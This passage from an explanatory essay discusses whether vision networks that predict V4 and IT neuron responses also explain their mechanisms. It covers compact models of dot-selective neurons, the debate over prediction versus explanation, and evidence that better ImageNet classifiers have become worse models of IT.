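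The compact models begin with similar filters for simple features such as edges and colours. Each model then combines their outputs in its own way, which makes it selective for something different. One model neuron detected dots, and the team traced its computation to form a hypothesis about the circuit that makes real V4 neurons respond to dots. Cowley suggests such neurons could help primates notice eyes.

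This is a claim about an algorithm, the kind that summary statistics support least, and so far it describes only the model. Compression finds one small computation that reproduces the neuron's responses, but the brain may use another. For example, a dot detector could subtract activity around a spot from activity at its centre, or it could combine several detectors for curved edges. Both might predict the same firing rates on every image tested. The compact model is useful because its hypothesis names specific parts that an experimenter can look for.

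Interpretability researchers could also use the method to compress the part of a vision network that drives a dot-selective unit, then check whether its steps resemble those in the model of the V4 neuron. Agreement between the steps would be less likely to happen by chance than agreement in responses alone, although both sets of steps would still describe models.

### Prediction without a shared mechanism

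The broader objection is that predictive accuracy, however high, does not show that two systems work the same way. The Transmitter's *Trading places* includes the argument that identifying a causal mechanism requires measuring and manipulating a system's parts, so benchmarks based purely on prediction cannot replace explanation. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes an exchange on this question between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, as several teams spend tens of millions of dollars on building such models.

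Feather and colleagues defend prediction partly by questioning interpretability, which they call "inherently subjective." They list simple, readable accounts of visual areas that failed to predict neural responses well. Their argument is a good reason not to accept an explanation merely because it is easy to understand, but it does not answer the objection, because an explanation may need other support in addition to predicting well.

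The objection is right about mechanism but weaker against claims about content. The claim that a unit and a neuron respond to face contours describes how their responses depend on images, and experimenters can test it by changing the images. Synthetic images allow a more thorough test than photographs. But experiments that only change the images do not manipulate the connections inside the brain or the network, so they cannot show how either one produces its response or what it does with that response.

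### Better classifiers and worse models of IT

In 2014, networks that classified objects more accurately also predicted IT better. Arend and colleagues found the same trend for single units in 2018, although their method favoured larger networks. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues reported that the trend had reversed, with networks becoming worse models of IT as their ImageNet accuracy rose. They found that the networks relied on different parts of images from those that drove IT, and that training networks to use features important to people removed the trade-off.

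Newer evidence mostly supports them on the central point. Mineault's November 2026 review cites a 2025 study by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet explained less of the variance in high-level visual neurons. Another 2025 study, by Gokce and Schrimpf, found that more training data kept improving the match with behaviour, while the match with neurons levelled off. The two studies differ on whether the match with neurons declines or only stops improving, but neither suggests that better classifiers will converge on IT by themselves.

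Mineault estimates that networks explain about half of the variance in IT responses, and that this has changed little in ten years. Feather and colleagues give a figure of about 90% for a classic benchmark, but it is measured relative to how well one animal's responses predict another's. If one monkey's responses explained about 55% of the variance in another's, a network that explained 50% would reach roughly 90% of that level. This is only a possible way to reconcile the two figures, because the benchmarks differ.

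Given this trend, results from AlexNet and VGG may overstate how useful IT is for checking interpretability claims about newer networks. If accurate classifiers increasingly rely on features that IT lacks, IT recordings can help check the labels of fewer of their units. Measuring reverse predictivity for each new network would show how many of its units' labels IT recordings can help check.
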